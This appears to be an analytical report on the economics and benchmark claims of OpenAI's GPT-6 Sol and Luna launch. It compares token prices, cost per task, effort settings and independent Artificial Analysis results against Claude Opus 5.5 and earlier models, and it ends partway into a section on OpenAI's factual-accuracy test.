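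Competition and efficiency could both explain the price cuts. A company's costs limit how far it can lower a price without losing money, while competition determines how much of a saving it passes on to customers. Savings alone don't explain the timing, because OpenAI had savings to pass on in July but left Sol's price unchanged, then cut it twice in the next two months.

### Whether Sol became a smaller model

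OpenAI may have made Sol smaller when it moved the model from the top of its range to the middle. A model that uses half as many parameters for each token needs roughly half the computation, so a smaller size could explain the entire price cut. GPT-6 Sol's input costs the same as GPT-5.6 Terra's, which is consistent with this. If GPT-6 Sol is also about Terra's size, its price needs little further explanation, and the main achievement is that better training made a Terra-sized model better than the old Sol.

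OpenAI has not disclosed the three figures that would distinguish between these explanations: the gross margin on each model before and after September 22, the number of parameters the old and new Sol use for each token, and the cost of serving a million tokens with each on the same hardware. Most likely, lower costs, perhaps partly from a smaller Sol, made the cut affordable, and competition determined its size and timing.

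### How fast prices fall at constant capability

Research on the wider market helps estimate how much of such a cut technical progress can explain. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of reaching a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token at the time, to account for models that had low token prices but used more tokens. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year.

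To remove the effect of shrinking margins, they looked only at open-weight models. Any hosting company can offer these, so none can charge much more than its costs. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attributed a factor of about three a year to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and more efficient designs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the underlying estimate for one science test as 3.22 (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75) and the hardware factor as about 1.3.

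Multiplying 3.22 by 1.3 gives a 4.2-fold fall in costs each year. At that rate, costs halve in about six months, though the confidence interval runs from four months to a year. Costs would have fallen by 29% over the 88 days between the announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol and the release of GPT-6 Sol, while Sol's input price fell by 60%. OpenAI may have accepted a thinner margin, but the gap doesn't prove that, because a new generation can bring many months of research to market at once.

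Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, puts more weight on competition. Du found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. OpenAI's September range, with cheaper lower tiers under a more expensive flagship, fits that pattern. A statistical test found a break in the price trend in May 2024, which Du interprets as a shift from technology to competition as the driver of falling prices. The test can show that the trend changed, but not why. The comparison with open-weight models is better evidence about causes, and Gundlach and colleagues concluded from it that algorithms contributed more than competition in 2024 and 2025.

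### When cheaper tokens lead to bigger bills

A bill is the price multiplied by the amount used. If the price halves, the bill rises only if use more than doubles. Economists measure this response as elasticity, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises total spending when elasticity is above 1.

Suppose a software company makes 2,000 changes to its code each day, and having an agent review a change costs $1.25. The company reviews the 400 riskiest changes, for $500 a day. Reviewing any of the others would be worth only about $1 to the company, so it skips them. If the price halves to 62.5 cents, the company reviews all 2,000, and its daily bill rises to $1,250. It spends two and a half times as much but is better off, because it pays $750 more for additional reviews worth about $1,600.

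OpenAI expects customers to respond in this way. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the July cuts "expand the range of work that becomes practical", Constellation Research reported. OpenAI's own researchers are an extreme case of heavy use. Pogorelec reported that the median researcher uses $600 of tokens a day at API prices, enough for about 960 of the 30-step agent sessions priced earlier on GPT-6 Sol, or 190 on Astra. Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $150,000 a year, and the 90th percentile, at $7,000 a day, comes to $1.75 million. These sums exceed OpenAI's actual costs if API prices include a margin. Few customers would use as much, because these researchers are skilled and their employer makes the tokens and doesn't bill them. But the use of coding agents at OpenAI also grew exponentially this year, and a customer whose use doubles after a 50% price cut spends as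 much as before.

Evidence from the market is mixed. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It found that overall demand responds little to price. Businesses with critical work pay for the models they need. The exceptions were some very cheap, fast models, which people used for so many more tasks that total token use rose sharply. This is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Luna is more likely than Sol to have this effect. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that halving the price would raise spending by about a third (an elasticity of 1.42), but it simulated the cut, so the result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

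A price cut can pay off for OpenAI even if customers' total spending across all providers doesn't rise, because it also takes business from rivals. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% in the quarter that included the July and August cuts, although new models and agents also contributed.

Customers can also spend more by moving to better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Customers with a fixed amount of work, such as a company that sorts the same number of invoices every month, are the most likely to save the full 50%.

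## OpenAI's benchmark claims and the cost of a finished task

A company that switches from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol for a fixed amount of work halves its bill only if the new model uses about as many tokens per job. Because the price list doesn't show token use, OpenAI stated most of its launch claims as cost per task, the average bill for one attempt at a benchmark task, which depends on both token prices and the number of tokens used.

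### How to calculate cost per task

The cost of one attempt is the number of tokens in each billing category times that category's price, added together:

attempt cost = (ordinary input × input price) + (cache writes × write price) + (cache reads × read price) + (output × output price)

Output includes the tokens a model uses for reasoning. Cost per task is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of tasks. A few very long attempts can dominate this average. If 99 attempts cost 10 cents each and one costs $20, the average is about 30 cents, three times the typical cost.

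A model with more expensive tokens can still be cheaper per task if it needs fewer steps. An agent resends its whole history at each step, so total input grows faster than the number of steps. The 30-step session priced earlier costs 62 cents on GPT-6 Sol with caching. Suppose another model charges twice as much for every kind of token but finishes the same job in 10 steps.

| | Sol's prices, 30 steps | Double prices, 10 steps |
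|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 78,000 tokens at $2.50 per million: $0.195 | 38,000 tokens at $5.00 per million: $0.190 |
| Cache reads | 1,392,000 tokens at $0.20 per million: $0.278 | 252,000 tokens at $0.40 per million: $0.101 |
| Output | 15,000 tokens at $10.00 per million: $0.150 | 5,000 tokens at $20.00 per million: $0.100 |
| Total | $0.62 | $0.39 |

The second model's bill is 37% lower, and it stays cheaper as long as it finishes in 16 steps or fewer. Franzen likewise noted that the economics of agents increasingly depend on how many calls they make to a model and how much context they resend.

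Real models show the same effect. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) compares two models with identical input and output prices. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 10–30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, yet at max effort it cost 31% less per task ($0.72 against $1.05). Its cache reads cost half as much, which would save 22% in the 30-step session above. The rest of the saving presumably came from sending less input, or from tasks where cache reads made up more of the bill than in that session.

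### Cost per attempt and cost per success

The cost of running a model on a benchmark includes its failed attempts. If each attempt either passes or fails, the cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs 30 cents per attempt and passes 25% of its tasks costs $1.20 per success, while one that costs 50 cents per attempt and passes 60% costs about 83 cents. The benchmarking site CentralGauge publishes a version of this figure, calculated as total cost divided by the number of tasks passed.

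A completed task costs much more than an attempt on AutomationBench, the test behind OpenAI's claim that Sol beats Claude Opus 5 at 9% of the cost. In the results OpenAI published with Astra on September 3, Opus 5's best score was 26.9%, and Astra had the top score, 41.4%. If these scores are the share of workflows completed, each workflow Opus 5 completed cost 3.7 times as much as an attempt, and even Astra failed more often than it succeeded.

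Dividing cost by the success rate doesn't weaken OpenAI's comparison, though. Sol scored higher than Opus 5 and cost less, so its cost per success was below 9% of Opus 5's. Where Sol scored slightly lower than a rival, as on the coding test DeepSWE, the division changes the comparison very little.

The cost of checking a model's work can matter more than the cost of its tokens. Suppose one model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time. The tokens for each success cost 20 cents on average with the first model and $1.67 with the second. If a person also spends $10 worth of time reviewing each attempt, the totals become $20.20 and $18.33. The second model is cheaper per success whenever a review costs more than $4.40.

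Cost per task also leaves out waiting time. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75.

### The results OpenAI published

*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* and Pogorelec report comparisons on five capability tests. OpenAI also tested factual accuracy and alignment.

| Test | OpenAI's model | Compared with | OpenAI's cost per task |
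|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Sol at xhigh: higher score | Claude Opus 5 at max | 91% lower |
| AutomationBench | Luna at high: 5.4 points higher | GPT-5.6 Luna | 58% lower |
| Agents' Last Exam | Sol at max: 56.4% | Claude Opus 5's best score | 60% lower |
| FrontierCode | Sol: about equal | Claude Fable 5.1 at xhigh | "much lower" |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Sol at max: 68.8% | Claude Fable 5's best score, 69.9% | about 80% lower |
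| OSWorld 2.0 offline | Sol at xhigh: 60.5% | Claude Opus 5 at medium, 60.3% | about 80% lower |

Agents' Last Exam, like AutomationBench, tests complex professional work. FrontierCode and DeepSWE test software engineering. For FrontierCode, OpenAI had told Astra to aim for "clean, mergeable code", meaning code that a project's maintainers would accept. In OSWorld 2.0, a model operates a computer. Its offline set contains the tasks that work without an internet connection. For this set, OpenAI reported partial scores, which give credit for incomplete work.

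The savings have different causes. Luna's 58% saving is almost exactly what its lower prices would produce, since input became 50% cheaper and output 58% cheaper. GPT-6 Luna did better work than its predecessor with about the same number of tokens, between 16% fewer and 1% more depending on the mix of input and output.

Price explains much less of Sol's 91% saving over Opus 5. It could explain the whole saving only if Opus 5's tokens cost 11 times as much as Sol's, and even the tokens of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's top model, cost only five times as much. If Opus 5 cost as much as Fable 5.1, Sol used 45% as many tokens as Opus 5, and if it cost as much as Opus 5.5, which is twice Sol's price, Sol used 18% as many. Sol very probably used less than half as many tokens, although both estimates assume that the two models had a similar mix of input, output and cached text.

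On DeepSWE it was the other way round. Fable 5.1's price is five times Sol's, so the same number of tokens costs 80% less at Sol's rates. If Fable 5 had the same rates as Fable 5.1, Sol used about as many tokens as Fable 5, and its cost advantage came entirely from its lower price.

### Two meanings of "frontier"

OpenAI used the word "frontier" in two senses in its announcement. It offered "frontier intelligence" for everyday work, which suggests ability close to that of the best models. It also wrote that Sol and Luna were "advancing the frontier on cost efficiency". Here the frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost, so a cheap model can be on it with a mediocre score.

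OpenAI's earlier results help separate the two claims. The table compares Sol's launch scores with the best scores OpenAI published for other models on September 3, at any effort level.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 56.4% (max) | 53.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 48.7% | – |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 68.8% (max) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 69.9% | 73.8% |
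| OSWorld 2.0 offline | 60.5% (xhigh) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 70.2% | – | – |

Sol scored below the model it replaced by 3.9 points on DeepSWE and 5.2 points on OSWorld, so the general statement that both new models improved on their predecessors doesn't hold for these two results. Sol may do better on OSWorld at max effort, and chance may account for part of either gap. The DeepSWE conditions do seem comparable, since Fable 5 scored 69.9% in both sets of results.

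Agents' Last Exam provides the best support for the first claim. Sol beat both its predecessor and Opus 5 on it, but led Opus 5 by only 0.9 points. On a test with 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks, a score near 56% has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 1.6 points. The two models are better described as tied, which is still a good result for Sol because it cost 60% less.

The FrontierCode results also give some support to GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's September 3 results include FrontierCode scores for a main set of tasks and an extended set. On the main set, Fable 5.1's best score was 50.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 47.5%. If GPT-6 Sol matched Fable 5.1's best score, it improved on its predecessor by about three points.

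These results support the cost-efficiency claim much better than the claim to frontier intelligence. Judging by all five tests, Sol is about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol overall, better at office work and possibly worse at operating a computer, and it costs about half as much or less. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reports the only independent measurement from launch day, which also put Sol just one point above its predecessor.

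### Which tests and which rivals

OpenAI's announcement has sections on professional work, coding and computer use, but none on science, mathematics or cybersecurity, all of which featured in Astra's launch. This is reasonable for models meant for repeated office and programming work, but it limits the claim of "frontier intelligence" to that kind of work.

The choice of rivals is harder to defend, because it changed from test to test. OpenAI compared Sol with Fable 5 on DeepSWE, although Opus 5 had scored 3.8 points higher than Fable 5. On FrontierCode it chose Fable 5.1, which had scored lower on the main set than either Opus 5 or Fable 5. On AutomationBench it chose Opus 5 for the headline comparison, although Fable 5.1 had the best score of any Claude model, 31.4%. Sol's win over Opus 5 therefore didn't show that it had beaten Anthropic's best model at office work.

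Sol may not even be more cost-efficient than Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Flash scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, five points more than Sol, and its tokens cost 62.5% less. It was therefore also cheaper on that test, unless it used at least 2.7 times as many tokens as Sol.

But DeepSWE separates models poorly. All six models in OpenAI's September 3 results scored between 67.4% and 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, their scores ranged from 19.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 57.9% for Astra. Gemini's DeepSWE result is a reason to try it on routine coding, but only weak evidence that it is the stronger coding model.

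### How effort settings change a comparison

OpenAI compared Sol at xhigh effort with Opus 5 at medium on OSWorld, and with Opus 5 at max on AutomationBench. The mismatched effort labels aren't a problem in themselves, because each company defines its own settings, and "medium" may mean a different amount of work on Claude than on GPT-6.

A fair comparison can measure cost at equal scores or scores at equal cost. OpenAI did the first on OSWorld, choosing settings at which both models scored about 60%. This helps a buyer who is satisfied with 60%. A buyer who needs 70% can get it from Opus 5 at a higher setting, but Sol at xhigh falls about ten points short.

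The concern with running Opus 5 at max on AutomationBench is that the last few points of a score are usually the most expensive. TheWinCentral reported results for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on the coding test SWE-rebench. Raising the effort from medium to xhigh increased its score from 58.9% to 62.7% and its cost per task from about $0.98 to $2.25. Over 1,000 tasks, xhigh would cost about $1,270 more and solve 38 more tasks. Each additional solved task would cost about $33, compared with $1.66 for each task solved at medium.

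If Opus 5 has a similar curve, a lower setting would cut its cost by 56% for a small loss in score. Sol would then cost about 21% as much as Opus 5 instead of 9%, which is still a large advantage but less than half the advertised one.

Higher effort can lower a score. On a coding index run by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points higher at xhigh effort than at max, so Sol's 68.8% on DeepSWE, measured at max, may not be the best it can do.

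The 9% figure comes from one pair of points on OpenAI's charts, and headlines repeated it without the settings. In OpenAI's defense, the charts plot several effort levels for each model, so anyone who studies them can compare whole curves and choose their own points.

### Harnesses and estimated costs

The 37-point gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much the harness can affect a result. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that the harness is now part of the benchmark number. OpenAI's notes to the September 3 results say that it ran GPT models in its research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output.

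The notes also give some reasons to trust the results. Opus 5's OSWorld results came from OSWorld's creators, who used the official settings. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to avoid needless files and follow a project's conventions. It based them on similar instructions in Codex and did not optimise them for the test, so developers who use Codex would get much the same help. If Sol had the same instructions and Fable 5.1 did not, part of Sol's FrontierCode score is due to those instructions.

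Published AutomationBench scores for GPT-5.6 Sol differ, and nobody has explained why. Wade Foster of Zapier, the company that made the test, gave the score as 28.8% in a post reproduced by eChai Ventures, while OpenAI's table listed 18.1%. Both gave Astra 41.4%. The two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol may come from different test versions, effort settings or harnesses. By Zapier's figure, GPT-5.6 Sol would already have been ahead of the 26.9% that OpenAI listed for Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol's win would be a smaller advance.

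OpenAI attached a note about Claude Fable 5.1 to its AutomationBench chart, but the note breaks off in Pogorelec's article after "The datapoint for Claude Fable 5.1 understate". The chart may understate the model's score, in which case a correction would favour Fable 5.1, or its cost, in which case a correction would favour Sol. Neither correction would affect the comparison with Opus 5.

The costs are probably estimates. When it introduced GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it calculated API costs by observing how its models behaved in production and then simulating the tests offline. It warned that real results "may vary substantially". If OpenAI used the same method in September, its estimates for Claude may be less accurate, because it can't observe Anthropic's models in production.

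Caching is the most likely source of a large error. It cut the cost of the 30-step session to a fifth, so a calculation that assumed good caching for Sol and none for Opus 5 would exaggerate Sol's advantage about fivefold. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but even in that worst case, Sol would cost only 45% as much as Opus 5 on AutomationBench. The two costs would be about equal only if this error were combined with the full effect of a lower effort setting. An error of two and a half times would be enough to eliminate the 60% saving on Agents' Last Exam.

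### A rival that had just been replaced

Claude Opus 5.5 came out roughly ninety minutes before OpenAI's announcement, according to Digital Matters. OpenAI could not have tested the model, calculated its costs and redrawn the charts in that time. Opus 5 was the right comparison when OpenAI did the work, and the result still holds for Opus 5.

That was still the wrong comparison for someone choosing a model on September 23. Gangwar described Opus 5.5 as faster and more affordable than Opus 5, so the cost gap between Opus 5.5 and Sol was probably smaller than in OpenAI's figures. Opus 5.5's tokens cost twice as much as Sol's, so it would have to do the same work with half as many tokens to match Sol's cost per task.

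## Independent tests and the comparison with Claude Opus 5.5

By the end of September, Artificial Analysis had run Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 through the same tasks. Opus 5.5 scored ten points higher than Sol at its highest effort setting, for almost six times the cost per task, and about four points higher at its default setting, for about a quarter more. Artificial Analysis found Sol hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but about half as expensive to use.

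### How Artificial Analysis builds its indexes

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a model's results on several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists the ten benchmarks in v4.3.2, the version used for its late-September results. They cover office work, coding, physics, factual knowledge and reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so developers can't pick which scores to show.

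Four of the ten tests carried over into the next version, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains how each works. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks within four large office projects. Graders compare models' work in pairs, and the results produce an Elo rating, as in chess. AutomationBench-AA, an adaptation of the office test that OpenAI used, has 657 workflows, and a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a safety rule. GDP.pdf has questions about long documents, and a model gets credit only for answers that meet every criterion. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, with three attempts at each.

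The index's weights are a matter of judgement. In v5, the October version, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. AA-Briefcase, which tests long projects, counts for 15%, and AutomationBench-AA, which tests short workflows, counts for 5%, so being good at long projects raises a model's score more. Artificial Analysis also weights the cost per task, so that figure is an average over the index's mix of work, not the price of any particular job.

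The Coding Agent Index tests a model together with its harness. Artificial Analysis runs OpenAI's models in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, each company's own coding agent. This is close to how programmers use the models, but a gap between Sol and Opus 5.5 on this index could come from the harness, the model, or both.

### Why scores from different versions don't compare

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 on the Intelligence Index on July 9, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). It scored 61 on September 3. A few days later its score fell to 47 because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests with harder ones.

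Artificial Analysis made the changes in two steps. On September 4, it added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models had little left to gain (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three days later, it replaced a customer-support test with AutomationBench-AA and moved to a newer Terminal-Bench (Artificial Analysis, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 on the resulting version, v4.3 (Artificial Analysis, *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*).

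Changing the tests can also change the gap between two models. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 61 in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but by late September Astra was six points ahead. In between, Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase, on which Astra had done much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and removed the customer-support test, on which Astra had done slightly worse. It had been preparing the changes for months, so there is no reason to think it made them to help OpenAI.

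| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.1.1, September 3 | 61 | – | 61 | – |
| v4.3.2, late September | 47 | 48 | 53 | 58 |
| v5, October 27 | – | – | 57 | 58 |

All scores are for max effort, and Astra's 53 is calculated from the gaps between models that Artificial Analysis reported. Sol's 48 puts it five points behind Astra, but comparing it with the 61 that Astra scored at its launch would wrongly suggest a gap of 13. The gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 shrank from five points to one when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced v5, which gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. Keeping questions or answers private makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test, deliberately or by accident.

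The cost per task also changes with the version. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists Astra at $1.67 per task on v4.1.1. On v4.3.2, Astra cost $3.26 per task, although OpenAI had not changed its price. On the Coding Agent Index, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 in July and about 65 in early September.

### Sol and Luna against their predecessors

Digital Matters reported Artificial Analysis' launch-day scores as 48 for GPT-6 Sol and 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis confirmed the one-point gap a week later, when it measured GPT-6.1 Sol against both models. GPT-6 Sol scored 47.5 to one decimal place, so the gap before rounding could be anywhere from almost zero to about one point.

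The difference in cost is much clearer. GPT-6 Sol cost $1.05 per task, 47% less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.99. OpenAI had halved every token price, so the same number of tokens would have cost just under $1.00. Sol therefore used about 6% more tokens than its predecessor, and the saving came entirely from the lower prices. Compared with Astra, Sol used about 60% more tokens at a fifth of the price per token, which made it about two-thirds cheaper per task.

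The evidence on GPT-6 Sol's coding ability is mixed. It completed 43.9% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so the standard error of each score is between 3.5 and 6 points, and chance could explain the gain. On the Coding Agent Index, GPT-5.6 Sol was two points behind Astra on September 3, while GPT-6 Sol was five points behind at the end of the month. If Artificial Analysis did not revise that index in between, GPT-6 Sol scored about three points below its predecessor, which would fit the drop in OpenAI's own DeepSWE results.

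Digital Matters reported that GPT-6 Luna scored two points below GPT-5.6 Luna, the model it replaced, on the Coding Agent Index. The drop would matter little to most buyers, since GPT-6 Luna's tokens cost at most half as much, but it contradicts the general claim that both models improved.

Luna did better on a later test, FrontierCode 2.0, a new private version of the AI company Cognition's test of mergeable code. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported that Luna scored 25.2% in late October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7% at high effort, and the best open-weight model then available, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%. Luna came close to Google's much higher-ranked model on this kind of coding, although all three models failed most of the test.

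In *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war* (2026), the programmer Willison describes moving a public demonstration of a database assistant to Luna. Willison found the model fast and competent at writing database queries and small web applications. These first impressions come from a few hours with one application, but they concern the sort of narrow, repeated work that OpenAI recommends Luna for.

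### What Anthropic released

Anthropic aimed Claude Opus 5.5 at long-running coding agents, research and professional office work, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). It costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The previous five Opus models each cost $5 and $25. Anthropic also cut the price of cache writes from $6.25 to $5 and cache reads from $0.50 to $0.20.

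Anthropic claimed that typical work would cost about 40% less on the new model than on Opus 5, because its prices are lower and it needs fewer tokens. For an agent that uses caching well, the lower prices alone save almost that much. The table shows the cost of the 30-step session priced earlier, assuming each model uses the same number of tokens.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
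|---|---|---|---|
| 78,000 tokens of cache writes | $0.488 | $0.390 | $0.195 |
| 1,392,000 tokens of cache reads | $0.696 | $0.278 | $0.278 |
| 15,000 tokens of output | $0.375 | $0.300 | $0.150 |
| Total | $1.56 | $0.97 | $0.62 |

In the table, Opus 5.5 costs 38% less than Opus 5 for the same number of tokens. Sol costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5 for ordinary input, cache writes and output, but the same for cache reads, which make up most of a long session's input. Sol's bill is therefore 36% lower instead of 50%, and Opus 5.5 could match it by using about 36% fewer tokens.

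Anthropic's own benchmarks put Opus 5.5 ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on most measures, although Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much per token. Artificial Analysis's v4.3.2 ranking supports the claim about ability, with Opus 5.5 at max effort first of 212 models. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5 behaved better than the company's recent models on nearly every measure in an automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios.

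Artificial Analysis spent $8,708 running Opus 5.5 at max effort, or $5.98 per task. The model produced 260 million output tokens, about three times the median, and those tokens accounted for roughly $5,200 of the total.

Willison had a worse experience at the same setting. When asked to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, Opus 5.5 twice used up its limit of 128,000 output tokens on planning and never produced a drawing. Each failure took nearly 20 minutes and cost $2.56. Willison suspected that max was "effectively useless". I think that goes too far, because the setting topped a ranking based on hundreds of tasks, but few buyers will want to pay for it routinely, so the default setting makes a more practical comparison with Sol.

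### Why neither model wins at every budget

At its default effort, Opus 5.5 scored 51.2 on the Intelligence Index and cost $1.34 per task. Sol at max effort scored 47.5 and cost $1.06 per task, though Artificial Analysis gave $1.05 elsewhere. At these settings, Opus 5.5 scores 3.7 points higher for 28 cents more per task. Raising Opus 5.5 to max effort adds almost seven points but costs another $4.64 per task.

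One model can beat another at every budget, meaning that it has a higher-scoring setting whatever the buyer is willing to spend per task. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every effort level of GPT-5.6 Terra, some level of Sol or Luna scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less, so a buyer who cared only about score and cost had no reason to choose Terra.

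Whether Sol or Opus 5.5 scores better probably depends on the budget. At $1.34 per task, Opus 5.5 scores higher than Sol does even at Sol's highest setting. Sol is probably ahead at the lowest budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort cost 26 cents per task on v4.3, so GPT-6 Sol would cost about 13 cents if it used the same number of tokens. Opus 5.5 would have to use very few tokens to compete at that price. Between those budgets, the comparison depends on how Opus 5.5 performs below its default setting, which these two results don't cover.

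The better choice also depends on the work. Sol and Opus 5.5 tied on business workflows, and Sol cost 40% as much, so it is the better buy there. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 completed 52.5% of tasks and Sol 43.9%. That 8.6-point gap is large enough to take seriously, but 66 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

If each attempt at a coding task cost as much as the average index task, a completed task would cost $2.41 with Sol and $2.55 with Opus 5.5. If a person also checked every attempt, Opus 5.5 would be cheaper per completed task once each check cost more than about 37 cents, which is well under a minute of a programmer's time. Sol makes more sense where software can check the result, or where the two models succeed equally often.

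Willison kept both, making Sol the default model in Codex and Opus 5.5 the default in Claude Code.

### A price cut or a better model

Digital Matters called the launch "A Price Cut That Arrived Dressed as a Model Launch", based on Artificial Analysis' scores, with Sol up one point and Luna down two on coding. Token use strengthens this argument. Simply halving the price of GPT-5.6 Sol would have given customers a score of 47 for about $1.00 per task, while the new model gave them 48 for $1.05.

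*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that it lowered prices while increasing capability. Sol's one-point rise on the index is an average, which can hide a real gain, and Sol did give far fewer wrong answers on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test when it didn't know the right one. But that improvement counts towards the index, so if it was a large part of the rise, Sol's average on everything else barely moved or fell.

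Equal quality at about half the cost per task is progress in itself. A budget of $1,000 covers about 950 index tasks on GPT-6 Sol, compared with about 500 on GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the launch, a buyer limited to $1.05 per task had to run GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower effort setting, which usually meant a lower score. The gain is larger for customers of GPT-5.6 Terra, which had the same input price as GPT-6 Sol and scored four points below GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Willison wrote that any remaining reasons to use Terra had "just evaporated".

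The two sides disagree about what counts as progress, so both can accept these figures. Sol is clearly an advance for buyers. It is also a technical advance to the extent that the price cut came from better technology rather than a lower profit margin. But Sol is not noticeably more capable than the model it replaced. The clear rise in capability came a week later, when GPT-6.1 Sol gained four points at the same input and output prices.

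### How well the results match OpenAI's

Artificial Analysis confirms OpenAI's central claim about cost and, like OpenAI's published scores, places GPT-6 Sol at about the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis helped OpenAI evaluate GPT-5.6 before its release, so the two sources are not entirely separate, but it published less flattering results than OpenAI did.

OpenAI claimed that Sol beat Opus 5 on AutomationBench at 9% of the cost, but Sol only tied with Opus 5.5, at 40% of the cost. Effort settings and Opus 5.5's lower running cost could explain most of the gap between those percentages. Going by the GPT-5.5 example, running Opus 5 below max effort could have raised Sol's relative cost to about 21%. If Opus 5.5 then does the same work for 40% less, as Anthropic claimed, the figure rises to about 34%. OpenAI's figure may well have been accurate for the model and setting it chose, but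 it was a poor guide to what a buyer would save on the day it was published.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60% on AutomationBench-AA but 18.1% on AutomationBench in OpenAI's table, so scores are comparable only within each test. Luna's mixed results are easier to reconcile, because it could improve at office workflows, as OpenAI reported, and still get worse at coding.

Sol trails Opus 5.5 by ten points and Astra by five, which counts against OpenAI's claim to "frontier intelligence". OpenAI's claim to lead on cost efficiency fared better as its range developed. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's models made up most of the frontier for cost per task by November 17, and the only other models on it were from Anthropic and Meta.

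## The claim that Sol makes half as many mistakes

Sol scored about the same as its predecessor on the Intelligence Index, so OpenAI's best argument that Sol is better as well as cheaper is its claimed gain in factual accuracy. OpenAI tested the models internally on de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* reports that Sol makes about half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and approaches Astra's reliability at a much lower cost.

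Sol probably makes fewer factual mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol. The one-half figure is less certain because it depends on how OpenAI chose the conversations and counted the mistakes. Users also can't tell from it how often Sol is wrong.

### How OpenAI runs the test

The main description of the test is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI added an appendix on Sol and Luna on September 22.

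The conversations come from users of OpenAI's "prior models" who flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures the share of a new model's responses in these conversations that contain any factual error (the mistake rate) and the share that repeat the error the user flagged (the repeat rate). Suppose a user asked when a museum opened and why it later closed, and flagged the opening date as wrong. If the new model gets the date right but the reason wrong, its response counts toward the mistake rate but not the repeat rate.

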